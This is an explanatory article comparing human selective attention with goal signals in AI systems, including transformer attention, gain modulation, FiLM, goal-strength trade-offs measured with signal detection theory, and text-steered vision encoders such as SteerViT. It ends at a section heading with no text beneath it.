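# Goal signals and selective attention in AI systems: how a goal steers what is perceived and retrieved, and how that fails

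## What selective attention is, and what counts as a goal signal in a machine

Selective attention means processing some of the available information more fully than the rest. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly in vision, and have found that a person's goal changes where they look and what they notice, as well as what they then do. Engineers have applied the same idea to AI in several ways. They can make a vision network more sensitive to a target's features, feed it a written question, give a language model an instruction, or have a program search its stored documents for material relevant to a task. In each case they hope to install a goal signal, which is a representation of the current goal, separate from the input being processed, that alters how the system processes that input. Although the word "attention" is used for both people and machines, it is hard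 to tell whether a particular machine has a goal signal and whether that signal works as a person's goal does.

### Looking for keys in a kitchen

*The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Roads and Love, 2020) uses the example of someone looking for car keys in a kitchen to show that a goal can help perception but also cause mistakes. The searcher favours small, metallic things, which makes the keys easier to find but also makes the searcher more likely to mistake a fork half hidden by a chopping board for the keys. The goal causes this added risk, since the fork looks the same whether or not anyone is searching for keys.

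If a warning light on the oven starts to flash, the searcher's eyes go to it, although it has nothing to do with keys. This pull comes from salience, the degree to which something stands out from its surroundings. Theeuwes (2018), in *Visual Selection*, describes a laboratory version that he developed in the early 1990s. Observers search for one odd item, such as the only circle among diamonds, while another item on the screen has an odd colour. The coloured item is never the target, but it still slows people down. The slowing disappears when the experimenter makes the colour less conspicuous.

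A third influence, which psychologists call selection history, is a bias towards whatever drew attention or brought a reward before, regardless of the present goal. If the keys hung for years on a hook by the door, the searcher may still glance there, even knowing that the hook now holds the dog's lead. An experiment by Hickey, Chelazzi and Theeuwes, which Theeuwes recounts, set selection history against the goal. Participants searched for a coloured target and sometimes received a high reward. After a high reward, the target and the distractor swapped colours 80 per cent of the time. The experimenters told participants that this would usually happen, so the profitable strategy was to expect the other colour. Participants could not do this, and stayed biased towards the colour that had just been rewarded, which impaired their search and reduced their winnings.

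### One map, and a competition

If three influences act at once, something has to combine them. Many theories give this job to a priority map, a representation of the visual field in which each location has a level of activation and attention usually goes to the highest peak. Liesefeld, Lamy and colleagues (2024), in *Terms of debate*, a glossary that 21 researchers from rival camps worked out together, describe the activation as some weighted combination of the influences that a theory admits. They reserve the term salience map for a map that the stimulus alone determines. In its simplest form the combination is a sum:

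priority(x) = w₁ · goal(x) + w₂ · salience(x) + w₃ · history(x)

Here x is a location and the w's are weights. Suppose the keys have a goal value of 0.8 and a salience of 0.1, the flashing light has a goal value of 0 and a salience of 1, and we ignore history. With both weights at 1, the light scores higher, 1.0 to 0.9. If we double the weight on the goal, the keys score higher, 1.7 to 1.0. So the strength of a goal's influence can change while the goal stays the same.

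Real search is more complicated than this. Liesefeld and colleagues point out that the effect of salience may fade within moments, while the goal keeps directing shifts of attention. They add that in some models there is no single winner, and locations are processed in parallel, each according to its activation. They also concede that their terms fit displays of coloured shapes better than somebody's home. Their definition of a feature covers mainly sensory properties such as hue and orientation, and excludes "car-keyness".

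The map describes where attention goes, but not why objects have to compete for it. Desimone and Duncan (1995), in *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention*, explain the competition by the anatomy of vision. Along the brain pathway that recognises objects, neurons at each stage respond to a larger patch of the visual field than neurons at the stage before, from about 0.2 degrees across at the start to about 25 at the end. A late, colour-sensitive neuron that added up everything in so wide a patch might give the same response to one red object, two yellow ones or three green ones. Objects inside the patch therefore compete for representation, and a short-term description of what the person needs, called the attentional template, favours objects that match it. In this account, known as biased competition, attention is the outcome of many such contests rather than an inner spotlight.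 The account also explains the fork, because objects that resemble the target partly match the template and get some of the same advantage, so each additional one typically adds about 50 milliseconds to a hard search.

Desimone and Duncan suspected that the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, was an important source of the bias, but they did not specify the mechanism. Miller and Cohen (2001) proposed one in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*. In their theory, the prefrontal cortex maintains patterns of activity that represent a goal and the means to achieve it, and these patterns send bias signals to the regions that handle perception, movement and memory retrieval. Their example is a pedestrian who habitually looks left before crossing a street but is now in England and needs to look right. The kerb looks the same in either country, but while the knowledge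 of being in England stays active, it favours the weaker pathway, from seeing the kerb to looking right. If that activity subsides, the pedestrian looks left out of habit.

Damage to the prefrontal cortex has roughly the effect that the theory predicts. Patients can learn to sort cards by one rule but fail to adapt when the rule changes. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, cites later evidence that sustained prefrontal activity encodes the feature a subject is attending to, and that performance suffers when experimenters inactivate one of the areas involved. When a cue directs attention to the part of the visual field that a visual neuron covers, the neuron's firing typically rises by a moderate 20 to 30 per cent.

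### The quarrel over "top-down"

Psychologists long sorted the causes of attention into two kinds: top-down, where goals or expectations drive it, and bottom-up, where the properties of the input do. Looking at the hook by the door fits neither kind well, because the hook isn't conspicuous and looking there works against the searcher's goal. In 2012 Awh, Belopolsky and Theeuwes argued that the two-way division had failed and that selection history should be a separate category alongside goals and salience. Theeuwes went further when he restated the argument in 2018. He equated top-down control with deliberate control, which is slow and effortful, and concluded that people exercise it far less often than researchers assume. He notes that a voluntary shift of attention after a verbal cue takes 200 to 300 milliseconds, while an involuntary shift to something that appears suddenly takes only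 about 100.

Gaspelin and Luck (2018) objected to the vocabulary in *“Top-down” Does Not Mean “Voluntary”*. Perception researchers have traditionally used "top-down" for the effects of context, learning and expectation, which need not be deliberate. For example, a reader sees the same ambiguous letter as an A in CAT and an H in THE, without effort or intention. By that definition, selection history is also a top-down influence. *What is Bottom-Up and What is Top-Down in Predictive Coding?* had already suggested that the third category in the 2012 proposal might not help, because selection history was defined so broadly.

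Sisk, Remington and Jiang (2018), in *The Risks of Downplaying Top-Down Control*, doubt that every influence on attention feeds a single map. When people learn where targets tend to appear, the resulting habit seems to change the direction in which they prefer to shift attention. Such habits resist transfer to other tasks, which would be odd if they had altered a map that all tasks share. They also do not accept that deliberate goals matter little because they are rare. In listening experiments they cite, 33 per cent of participants noticed their own name in a channel they were ignoring, while 80 per cent attended to that channel when the experimenter had told them that new instructions might come over it. In comparable visual tasks, goals had twice the effect of learned regularities.

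The dispute over terminology has since eased. Theeuwes and Gaspelin both co-authored the 2024 glossary, in which Liesefeld and colleagues call the controversy "mainly semantic" because most researchers now agree that goal-directed guidance and selection history are different things, however selection history is classified. The single map is still in question. The agreed distinction is the useful one for people building machines. A system may also favour an input because of its current goal or because of what training rewarded, and only the first preference should change when the goal does.

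### From features to the attention formula

In a neural network, a feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, such as an edge or a metallic sheen. Engineers can imitate the brain's bias signals quite directly with gain modulation, which multiplies the activity of feature detectors by weights that depend on the goal.

Language models, by contrast, operate on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They turn each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the initial embedding to a dictionary entry, which is the same wherever the word occurs. A reader uses the surrounding words to work out what each word means in a sentence, and transformer attention adjusts embeddings in a similar way. In attention, each position in the network takes a weighted average of information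 from other positions. This operation gives the transformer, the network design used in present-day language models, most of its power.

For each token the network multiplies the embedding by three matrices, which training has fixed, and so obtains three further lists of numbers. The first is a query, which serves to find matching tokens. The second is a key, against which the network compares queries (the name has nothing to do with car keys). The third is a value, the information that the token contributes where the match is good. Stack the queries, keys and values of all the tokens as the rows of three matrices, Q, K and V. In the notation of *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) and most other accounts, the operation is then:

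attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here d is the number of entries in each query or key. The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of tokens. Each score is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing merely because the lists are long. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1.

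We can work out the new representation of "fork" in the phrase "dropped tuning fork", using invented numbers and much shorter lists than real models use. Here d is 4, so √d is 2, and the query of "fork" is (2, 1, 0, 0). Each value has two entries, the first for music and the second for cutlery.

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √d | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
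| dropped | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| tuning | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| fork | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |

The weights are e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The output for "fork" is 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10), or about (6.7, 2.4), which is closer to the musical meaning than to the cutlery one.

If we replace "tuning" with "the", and give "the" the key (0, 0, 1, 0) and the value (0, 0), the score for that position falls to 0. The attention weights become 0.21 for "dropped", 0.21 for "the" and 0.58 for "fork", and the output is (0, 5.8), which represents only the cutlery meaning. The attention weights changed because the input changed, while the trained matrices stayed the same.

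A transformer runs many of these operations in parallel in each layer. Each parallel operation, called a head, has its own matrices. In self-attention, the queries, keys and values all come from one sequence. In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence, such as a caption being generated, and the keys and values come from another, such as the patches of an image.

### Is it selective attention?

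Luo and colleagues hold that self-attention corresponds to bottom-up attention because the current sequence of inputs drives it, much as the flashing light drives the searcher's eyes. By their definition, a goal-directed signal must originate outside the system it acts on and must not depend on the stimulus. The wish to find the keys, for example, comes from outside the visual system, from some larger aim such as being on time for a morning meeting. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a different reason. Neuroscientists generally assume that a top-down signal's action on sensory areas is not coupled to the process that produced the signal. In a transformer, however, the attention weights are computed from the same representations that they then mix.

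Luo and colleagues took their examples of self-attention from translation and image classification, where a network performs one fixed task without instructions. A present-day language model receives an instruction along with its material, such as "list every clause about refunds" followed by a long contract. The instruction's tokens have keys and values like all other tokens, so they can enter the representation of the contract just as "tuning" entered that of "fork". If someone changes the instruction but not the contract, the model may process the contract differently, as a person does when given a new goal. The instruction arrives through the input, but this seems a weak objection to calling it a goal signal, since participants in attention experiments also receive their goals through their eyes and ears.

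Broader definitions allow this reading. Lindsay defines attention, in both brains and machines, as the flexible control of limited computational resources, and doesn't specify where the control must come from. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework of cognitive abilities for AI systems, defines selective attention as the ability to focus on information relevant to current goals and ignore the rest.

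Part of the objection still holds. The attention formula does not distinguish instructions from other tokens. The goal is a handful of tokens among perhaps thousands, and in each head it competes with all of them for weights that add up to 1. Miller and Cohen argue that a control system must hold the goal steady against distraction until the person achieves it, but still be able to update it when circumstances change. In their theory, the prefrontal cortex does this. A transformer may learn through training to treat instructions specially, but its architecture does not guarantee it.

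Experiments can therefore test whether a given model has a goal signal. It is reasonable to require that the goal be separable from the material, so that an experimenter can change the goal, hold the material fixed and look for a difference in processing. As Lindsay describes, neurophysiologists already identify the effects of attention this way, by looking for neural activity that differs with the cue alone while the stimulus stays the same. An instruction that passes such a test is a goal signal, even if Luo and colleagues would not accept it as one. A goal that exists only in a network's trained parameters does not qualify, because there is no separate representation to change.

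The second case can look like the first. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) trained four image-captioning models for two tasks, describing a scene and reporting what a person in the picture is paying attention to. It then compared the models' attention weights on 200 images with the gaze of 49 people who did the same tasks. In the two models that produced their captions with a transformer, the maps for the two tasks correlated at only about 0.34 and 0.35, compared with 0.66 for human gaze. The transformers' attention therefore appears to have depended on the task more than people's did, though the gap is a rough one because the human figure compares averages over two groups, which smooths out individual differences. But the researchers set the task by further training and used a different version of each model for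 each task. No instruction changed, so the result is not evidence that an instruction would have had the same effect. The transformers' maps were also less like human gaze than those of models with an older, recurrent caption-writer. They reached 47 to 74 per cent of the agreement that people show with one another, while the recurrent models reached 81 to 89 per cent, although their maps hardly changed between tasks.

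### The bottleneck that transformers lack

The comparison between machines and people is weakest on the word "limited" in Lindsay's definition. People have to select because their capacity is limited. *What Can Computational Models Learn From Human Selective Attention?* (Fu, Weber and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that visual attention can select 30 to 60 bits in a glimpse and that human information processing has an upper limit of around 50 bits a second. Desimone and Duncan illustrate the limit with a task in which letters flash up briefly and the viewer has to report only the black ones. Adding two more black letters sharply reduces the chance of reporting the first one, while adding white letters has little effect.

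A transformer is under no comparable pressure. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* explains that in self-attention every token gathers information from the rest. The network can do this for a whole passage at once. Softmax creates some competition, because within one head more weight on one token means less on the others. But a token that gets almost no weight in one head may get a lot in another, and it remains available in the next layer. Transformers have different limits: a maximum text length, the computation needed to compare every token with every other, and the detail lost in averaging.

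People and machines can behave similarly for different reasons. A person absorbed in a task can fail to notice something in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness, and limited capacity is a natural explanation. A model given a narrow instruction may leave the same thing out of its answer even though it encoded it in full, because training rewarded answers that keep to the question. More capacity would not help that model, but a different instruction might. To tell whether a model lacked capacity or encoded something and left it out, an investigator has to examine the processing that produced the answer as well as the answer itself.

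## Weighting visual features by the goal, and choosing how strongly

The most direct way to give a vision system a goal is to keep its structure and change how strongly its parts respond. Researchers have done this in convolutional neural networks, the standard image classifiers before vision transformers. These networks slide small filters across an image. Each filter responds to one pattern, and its responses at all positions form a grid called a feature map. Later layers apply filters to the maps of earlier layers, so they respond to more complex patterns. Gain modulation gives each feature map a weight that depends on the goal.

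### From a neuron's preference to a formula

Neuroscience supplied a rule for choosing the weights. In the feature-similarity gain model, which Treue and Martinez-Trujillo introduced in 1999, attention scales a neuron's activity up or down according to how much the neuron prefers the attended feature. The effect covers the whole visual field, so attention to blue strengthens the response to blue things wherever they are. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, turned the rule into a formula and tried it on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories:

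new activity = max(0, (1 + s · f) × input)

Here f is the feature map's tuning value for the target category. It is the map's average response to pictures of that category minus its average response to all pictures, divided by the standard deviation. The strength s is the same for every map. If s is 0.5, a map with a tuning value of 0.4 for clocks has its input multiplied by 1.2, and a map with a value of −0.4 has it multiplied by 0.8. If s is 0, the goal has no effect.

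Lindsay and Miller replaced the network's last layer with 20 yes-or-no detectors for things such as wall clocks and greenhouses. They made the task hard by laying two photographs over each other or putting four in a grid. Without attention, the detectors were right 64.4 per cent of the time on the overlaid photographs and 55.6 per cent on the grids; guessing would give 50 per cent on either. Gain modulation at the last convolutional layer added 18.8 and 22.8 percentage points respectively. These figures are close to the best the method can do, because they tried a range of strengths and kept the best one for each category. But the improvement also depended on choosing the right features, since scaling all the maps alike did not produce it and reversing the sign of the tuning values made performance worse.

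The experiment also tested whether changes as small as those in the brain could affect performance. The model needed to change its activity by only about 5 per cent to reproduce the difference between cued and uncued trials in several published experiments, mostly on people. Neurons in a motion-sensitive area of the monkey brain change by about 7 per cent. The match was poorer for one monkey experiment, where the model needed a change of roughly 12 per cent but the recorded neurons had changed by 3.6 per cent. Attention therefore probably does more in the brain than modulate gain, though gain modulation could account for much of the benefit.

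### Letting a question set the weights

The tuning rule works only for a category that somebody has measured in advance. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, removed this limit by training a second network to read a question in English and compute the weights from it. FiLM stands for feature-wise linear modulation. For each feature map x, the question-reading network produces two numbers, γ and β, and the vision network replaces x with:

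γx + β

A γ above 1 amplifies the feature, a γ of 0 switches it off, and a negative γ reverses its sign. β shifts every response by the same amount. Networks commonly set negative values to zero at the next step, which makes the shift act as a threshold. For example, with γ at 1 and β at −3, only responses above 3 stay above zero.

The vision network had four blocks with 128 feature maps each, so every question became 4 × 128 × 2 = 1,024 numbers, whatever the size of the image. Perez and colleagues tested it on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes. A typical question asks whether there are fewer tiny yellow cylinders than yellow metal cubes. The model answered 97.7 per cent correctly, compared with 92.6 per cent for people and 95.5 per cent for the best earlier method without extra supervision. The question could influence the answer only through the 1,024 numbers,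 so they were enough to convey a problem with several steps. The question is a goal signal by the test of changing the goal while holding the material fixed.

FiLM treats all positions in the image alike, yet the features the model used for its answers came mostly from areas near the objects it was asked about. This is probably because an amplified feature produces a large response only where it occurs. Weighting features can therefore direct processing to a place without an explicit map of places. CLEVR is an easy setting for this, since its scenes are artificial and all its answers come from a list of 28 words.

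### How strong should the goal be?

Perez and colleagues let training set the strength of the weights. Luo and colleagues varied it deliberately to measure the drawback that their example of the keys and the fork suggests. They also used VGG-16, and inserted 512 attention weights, one for each feature map, after the fourth of its five convolutional blocks. The weights start at 1 and cannot fall below 0, because the researchers consider negative weights unlike anything in the brain. Training changes only these weights.

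They first tried this on a photograph of a Dalmatian that many people cannot make out until someone tells them what it shows. The unmodified network's best guess was "shower curtain", with a probability of 5 per cent. With the weights for Dalmatians in place, the network gave "dalmatian" a probability of 55 per cent. A network that labelled every image a Dalmatian would also pass this test, so the main experiments also counted false alarms.

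The strength of the goal enters through the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For each image, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. Luo and colleagues multiplied it by α if the image belonged to the target category and by (1 − α)/(N − 1) if it did not, where N is the number of categories, here 1,000. They used five values of α:

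| α | Description | Weight of a target image relative to any other image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | No selective attention | 1 |
| 0.002 | Weak attention | About 2 |
| 0.5 | Balanced attention | 999 |
| 0.999 | Strong attention | 998,001 |
| 1 | Complete target focus | Other images count for nothing |

They trained a separate set of weights for each of 200 targets at each intensity, 1,000 sets in all. They tested every set on ordinary photographs, on blends of two photographs, and on natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that fool classifiers. One of these shows a dragonfly that a network confidently labelled a banana. They counted a hit when the network's top five guesses included the target and it was in the picture, and a false alarm when the guesses included the target but it was not in the picture.

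Hits and false alarms both rose with α on all three kinds of image. That alone doesn't tell us whether the goal improved perception, because a detector that simply says "yes" more often will also score more hits. Signal detection theory separates the two possibilities with two measures, computed from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the detector separates pictures with the target from pictures without it. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the detector requires before it answers "yes". The detector is strict when c is positive and lenient when c is negative.

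Suppose a detector has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. The z values are 0.84 and −1.28, which give a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. If strengthening the goal raises the hit rate to 0.95 and the false-alarm rate to 0.40, d′ falls to 1.90 and c falls to −0.70. The detector now finds more targets because its criterion is more lenient, but it is worse at telling targets from other things.

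In the experiments, c fell steadily as α rose. Sensitivity rose and then fell, peaking at an α of 0.5 on ordinary and blended photographs and at 0.999 on natural adversarial images. The adversarial images exploit the network's reliance on colour, texture and background. A stronger goal may help there because the network's ordinary evidence is misleading, but the study did not test this explanation.

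The best setting for ordinary photographs could lie well above or below the peak at 0.5, because Luo and colleagues tried no settings between one at which a target image counts twice as much as another image and one at which it counts 999 times as much. Their result still shows that some selective attention works better than none, and that complete focus on the target is too much.

A stronger goal also changed the pattern of the weights. As α increased, training set more of them to zero, which removed the corresponding features from all later processing. The ranking of the filters changed too, and the weights at α = 0.002 had a correlation of 0.62 with those at α = 0.5. In Lindsay and Miller's formula, by contrast, raising the strength only exaggerates a fixed pattern.

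### Attention that training produces

In the three studies above, the designers decided in advance that a goal would multiply features. Salehi, Lei and colleagues instead built a network with feedback connections to see how much of human attention would result from training it (*Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating*, *Nature Communications*, May 2026). Three of them, Lei, Benjamin and Kording, had written in *Object Based Attention Through Internal Gating* (2021) that models matching brain recordings could handle only extremely simple problems. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (Morgan, Albanna and Herman, 2025) likewise describes research on animal attention and AI attention as largely separate.

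The network of Salehi and colleagues has two pathways. A feature pathway carries the image up through convolutional layers to a narrow section called the bottleneck, which outputs a label. An attention pathway runs back down and produces an attention map for each layer by combining information from the bottleneck with the current task and with features from side connections. The network processes the image several times. On the first pass, the attention maps are flat. On later passes, the network multiplies the features at each position by 1 + 0.5a, where a is the map's value there, between −1 and 1. Attention at any one layer can therefore at most halve a response or increase it by half. A goal enters as a task number or as a prompt at the bottleneck, such as the digit to look for.

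Training penalises wrong labels and, in some tasks, attention maps that don't match the outline of the target. A single model learned seven tasks with handwritten digits, including tracking a moving digit and searching for a named one. A larger model searched for named animals in photographs. Its attention maps marked the right parts of the picture with 92 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent.

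For comparison with human experiments, the researchers trained small versions of the network on one task each. In one task, the network had to report which of up to eight striped patches, if any, had changed orientation. With a single patch, it detected a change of 7.9 degrees half the time. That threshold rose to 8.8 degrees with one distractor, 9.5 with three and 10.0 with seven. People show a similar effect, known as perceptual load, in which they notice less of other things when a task demands more.

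The researchers then used two patches and a cue that could point to one of them. The threshold was 8.2 degrees when the cue was correct, 8.8 when it was neutral and 10.1 when it pointed to the wrong patch. They call the last result a clear analogue of inattentional blindness. They also looked at individual units in a version trained to trace curves. As in recordings from monkeys, attention made the units respond more strongly but did not significantly change which orientation they preferred or how narrowly they were tuned to it.

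Not all of this behaviour emerged on its own. The designers built in the multiplication, and training determined which features to multiply. In the patch experiments, training also rewarded the network for producing the right attention map while the cue was on the screen. The comparison with inattentional blindness is loose because people in those studies miss something they did not expect, whereas the network had practised reporting changes at places the cue did not indicate.

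The experiments also leave open whether selective attention needs a bottleneck. During training the cue was right half the time, so favouring the cued patch improved performance. A system with unlimited capacity that had learned those odds would also be worse at detecting changes elsewhere. Extra patches could raise the threshold without any shortage of capacity, because the images contained noise and each patch is one more place where noise can look like a change. The side connections also let information pass between the pathways without going through the bottleneck. The experiments show that a network with these limits can reproduce effects of human attention, but showing that the limits are necessary would require training an otherwise identical network without them. The main article reports no such comparison for the patch tasks.

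Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*, had made a comparison of this sort on other tasks. They argued that feedback in a network causes confusion unless something restricts it, and so they divided each layer into modules. At each step, a module uses the attention formula to choose between the layer below, the previous state of the layer above and a "null" option that contains only zeros. They trained networks on small images and tested them on larger ones, with these results at the largest size:

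| Network | Digits, without feedback | Digits, with feedback | Photographs, without feedback | Photographs, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, no modules | 31.0% | 20.8% | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| Attention and modules | 50.3% | 51.4% | 46.8% | 52.2% |

Feedback did serious harm in one case, and only in the network without modules. This fits the argument for restricting information, but the figures are averages of three runs, and on photographs feedback helped both networks. The feedback also carried expectations that the network had formed from the input, not a goal that someone could set. The modules gave the higher layer only 2.86 per cent of their attention on average, but gave it more when the researchers replaced some of the pixels with noise. So a network can learn to vary the strength of a top-down signal, relying on it more when the input is poor.

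### Choosing the layer, the weights and the strength

Lindsay and Miller applied gain modulation to each convolutional layer of VGG-16 in turn and found that later layers generally gave larger improvements. The effect of a change at an early layer faded or even reversed as it passed through the network, because strengthening the features that respond most to a target at one layer does not necessarily strengthen those that respond most to it at the next. Modulating all layers at once was no better than modulating one.

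A goal can also be applied too late in the network. Luo and colleagues compared their 512 attention weights with retraining the last layer, a common way to adapt a network to a new task. In VGG-16, that layer has 4,096,000 weights to retrain for each goal, 8,000 times as many. With the same training procedure and α at 0.5, the attention weights gave a higher d′ on all three kinds of image. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that a change in the middle of the network affects every later layer, while retraining the last layer leaves the network's representation of the picture unchanged. Similarly, Lindsay and Miller found that making the final detectors more lenient, without changing the features, gave a worse trade-off between hits and false alarms than gain modulation at the last convolutional layer.

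These results favour a layer late in the network but before the final classification. However, both studies used VGG-16, in which each layer feeds only the next. Many newer networks have connections that skip layers, which Lindsay and Miller warn makes it harder to say how far a layer is from the output. It would be sensible to try several positions in such a network.

The choice of layer affects whether the builder can set the weights by hand. Tuning values are easy to obtain by showing the network some examples and recording which features respond. But a feature may respond strongly to clocks without helping the network recognise them. Lindsay and Miller also calculated gradients, which measure how a change in each feature map would affect the network's errors. The correlation between tuning values and gradients was only about 0.2 in the early layers and rose to about 0.5 in the late ones.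 Some features that responded strongly to a category even had negative gradients, so amplifying them made the network less likely to identify that category. Weights based on gradients did better than weights based on tuning when applied to the middle layers, and about equally well at the end of the network. Hand-set weights are therefore reasonable near the output, but further back they are better derived from task performance.

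Learned weights also have drawbacks. The method of Luo and colleagues needs labelled pictures and a separate round of training for each target. They expect searches for a cat and a dog to share more useful features than searches for a cat and a truck, but training each target separately makes no use of that overlap. They suggest training a network to produce the weights from the goal, which is essentially what FiLM does. A FiLM model can respond to a new question at once, and Perez and colleagues report that theirs coped with some unfamiliar kinds of question after few examples or none. The builder still has to check how the model handles goals unlike those in its training, because it will produce weights for any question, even when those weights are unsuitable.

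The strength with the highest d′ is not always the best one to use. Luo and colleagues tested with equal numbers of target and non-target pictures, but in many applications targets are rare. Suppose 10 pictures in 1,000 contain the target. The first detector in the illustration above, with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, would find 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms. The second would find one or two more and raise 396. That might be acceptable in a first screening for a dangerous fault, but hardly in a system that stops a production line at every alarm. The builder should choose the strength using material in which targets are as common as they will be in use, and should consider how much harm each kind of error would do.

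If the builder knows where the target will appear, they can weight that location instead of weighting the feature more strongly. Lindsay and Miller had their network detect stripes of a given orientation in one quarter of an image, and compared weighting the orientation with weighting the quarter. Weighting the quarter raised sensitivity more and lowered the criterion less.

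## Feeding a written goal into a vision model

Vision systems often receive their goal in words, such as a question about a photograph, the name of an object to find or an instruction to a robot. The designer has to choose where the model combines the words with the image. In late fusion, an encoder turns the image into features without access to the words, and a later component combines the two. In early fusion, the encoder also receives the words, which can change the features as it computes them. FiLM is an early-fusion method in which a question sets the weights of feature maps. Most systems that handle both images and text use late fusion.

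Late fusion lets the system encode an image once and then answer any number of questions about it, but the later component has only the finished features. If the features of a living-room photograph describe a cat and little else, that component can't recover details of the remote control beside it, whatever the question. Early fusion can make the encoder preserve more about the remote control, but the system must then encode the image again for every new question.

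### Words inside the encoder

In *Steerable Visual Representations*, Ruthardt, Gaur and colleagues (2026) added early fusion to existing image encoders and called the result SteerViT. The main version starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained only on images. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, with one extra token that summarises the whole image. A separate text encoder turns the prompt, for example "the fruit bowl with fresh red apples", into embeddings. The researchers froze the weights of both encoders and trained a small network to convert the text embeddings into the format of the image embeddings.

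They then inserted a cross-attention layer into every second block of the vision transformer, six in all. The patches supply the queries and the words supply the keys and values, and a gate controls how much information each patch takes in from the words:

new patch = old patch + tanh(α) × information from the words

Each inserted layer has its own α, a single number that training can change. The multiplier, tanh(α), stays between −1 and 1. Since α starts at 0 and tanh(0) is 0, the network initially behaves exactly like DINOv2. If α grows to 0.5, the layer adds the words' contribution at about 46 per cent of full strength. Training can still adjust α from zero because tanh is steepest there, so even a tiny change in α affects the output enough to show whether a stronger contribution from the words would help.

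The model was trained on referential segmentation, a task in which it is given a description and marks the image patches that show the thing described. The training set had 162,000 images and 2.28 million image-description pairs, or about 14 descriptions per image, so the model had to use the description as well as the image to choose which patches to mark. The added parts have 21 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in a typical multimodal language model.

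### What the words recover

To test whether a prompt can bring out an inconspicuous object, the researchers took 100 photographs of each of six scenes, such as kitchens and parks. They used an image editor to make five versions of each photograph, adding a different object to each version. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, a model had to pick another kitchen with a fruit bowl from the 495 edited versions of the other 99 kitchen photographs. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. DINOv2 succeeded only 43.7 per cent of the time, because its features mostly reflect the scene. SteerViT, given the object's description as a prompt with every picture, succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time. On a harder test with unedited photographs, SteerViT scored 25.4 per cent and DINOv2 scored 9.6 per cent.

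Attention inside the network also shifted. The researchers combined photographs in groups of four and compared the summary token's attention with the outline of a named object. They scored the match by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100 per cent if every patch of the object gets more attention than every patch outside it. DINOv2 scored 14.3 per cent and SteerViT scored 50.2 per cent.

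How much of this requires early fusion depends on what one compares it with. For CLIP and SigLIP, two encoders trained on captioned images, Ruthardt and colleagues simply added the text embedding to the finished image embedding, and retrieval improved by a negligible 0.02 per cent. This is a weak form of late fusion, since adding the same list of numbers to every picture leaves the differences between the pictures unchanged. The researchers also trained versions of SteerViT in which the text enters only after the encoder's last layer. These did much better:

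| How the text enters | MAE | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 21.8% | 38.3% | 43.7% |
| After the last layer (trained late fusion) | 41.0% | 75.4% | 93.3% |
| Inside the encoder (early fusion) | 74.9% | 91.3% | 96.0% |

With DINOv2, late fusion recovered nearly everything on this test, so the finished features evidently still contained information about the fruit bowl that the prompt could bring out. Early fusion helped more with the other two encoders, and with finer distinctions. In a test of recognising one particular object, such as somebody's own mug, SteerViT scored 58.1 per cent with a detailed description and the late-fusion version scored 36.6. With only a general word such as "mug", they scored 27.9 and 26.5, both below the 29.6 that DINOv2 achieved without text, so a prompt that is too general for the task may be slightly worse than none.

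Steering can also damage the features for other uses. An encoder that replaced its image features with the prompt would be perfectly steerable but useless for anything else. SAM3, a model for locating objects from descriptions, nearly matched SteerViT in retrieval, but its features did poorly on general vision tasks. The damage to SteerViT's features was small. Its accuracy at telling apart dog breeds, birds and cars was 87.7 per cent, compared with 89.0 for DINOv2 and 91.8 for the late version, while its score for outlining objects rose from 53.7 to 55.4. Without the gate, its accuracy on dog breeds, birds and cars fell to 83.5 per cent.

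The gate also lets a user change the goal's strength after training by multiplying every α by a factor between 0 and 1. At 0 the network is the original encoder, and at 1 the text has its full effect. A factor of 0.6 gave the best compromise for DINOv2 and SigLIP, with general quality slightly above the original encoder's and retrieval still good. Luo and colleagues had also found that an intermediate strength worked best for ordinary photographs, though their weights acted on the features of one target category.

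### Giving the wrong goal

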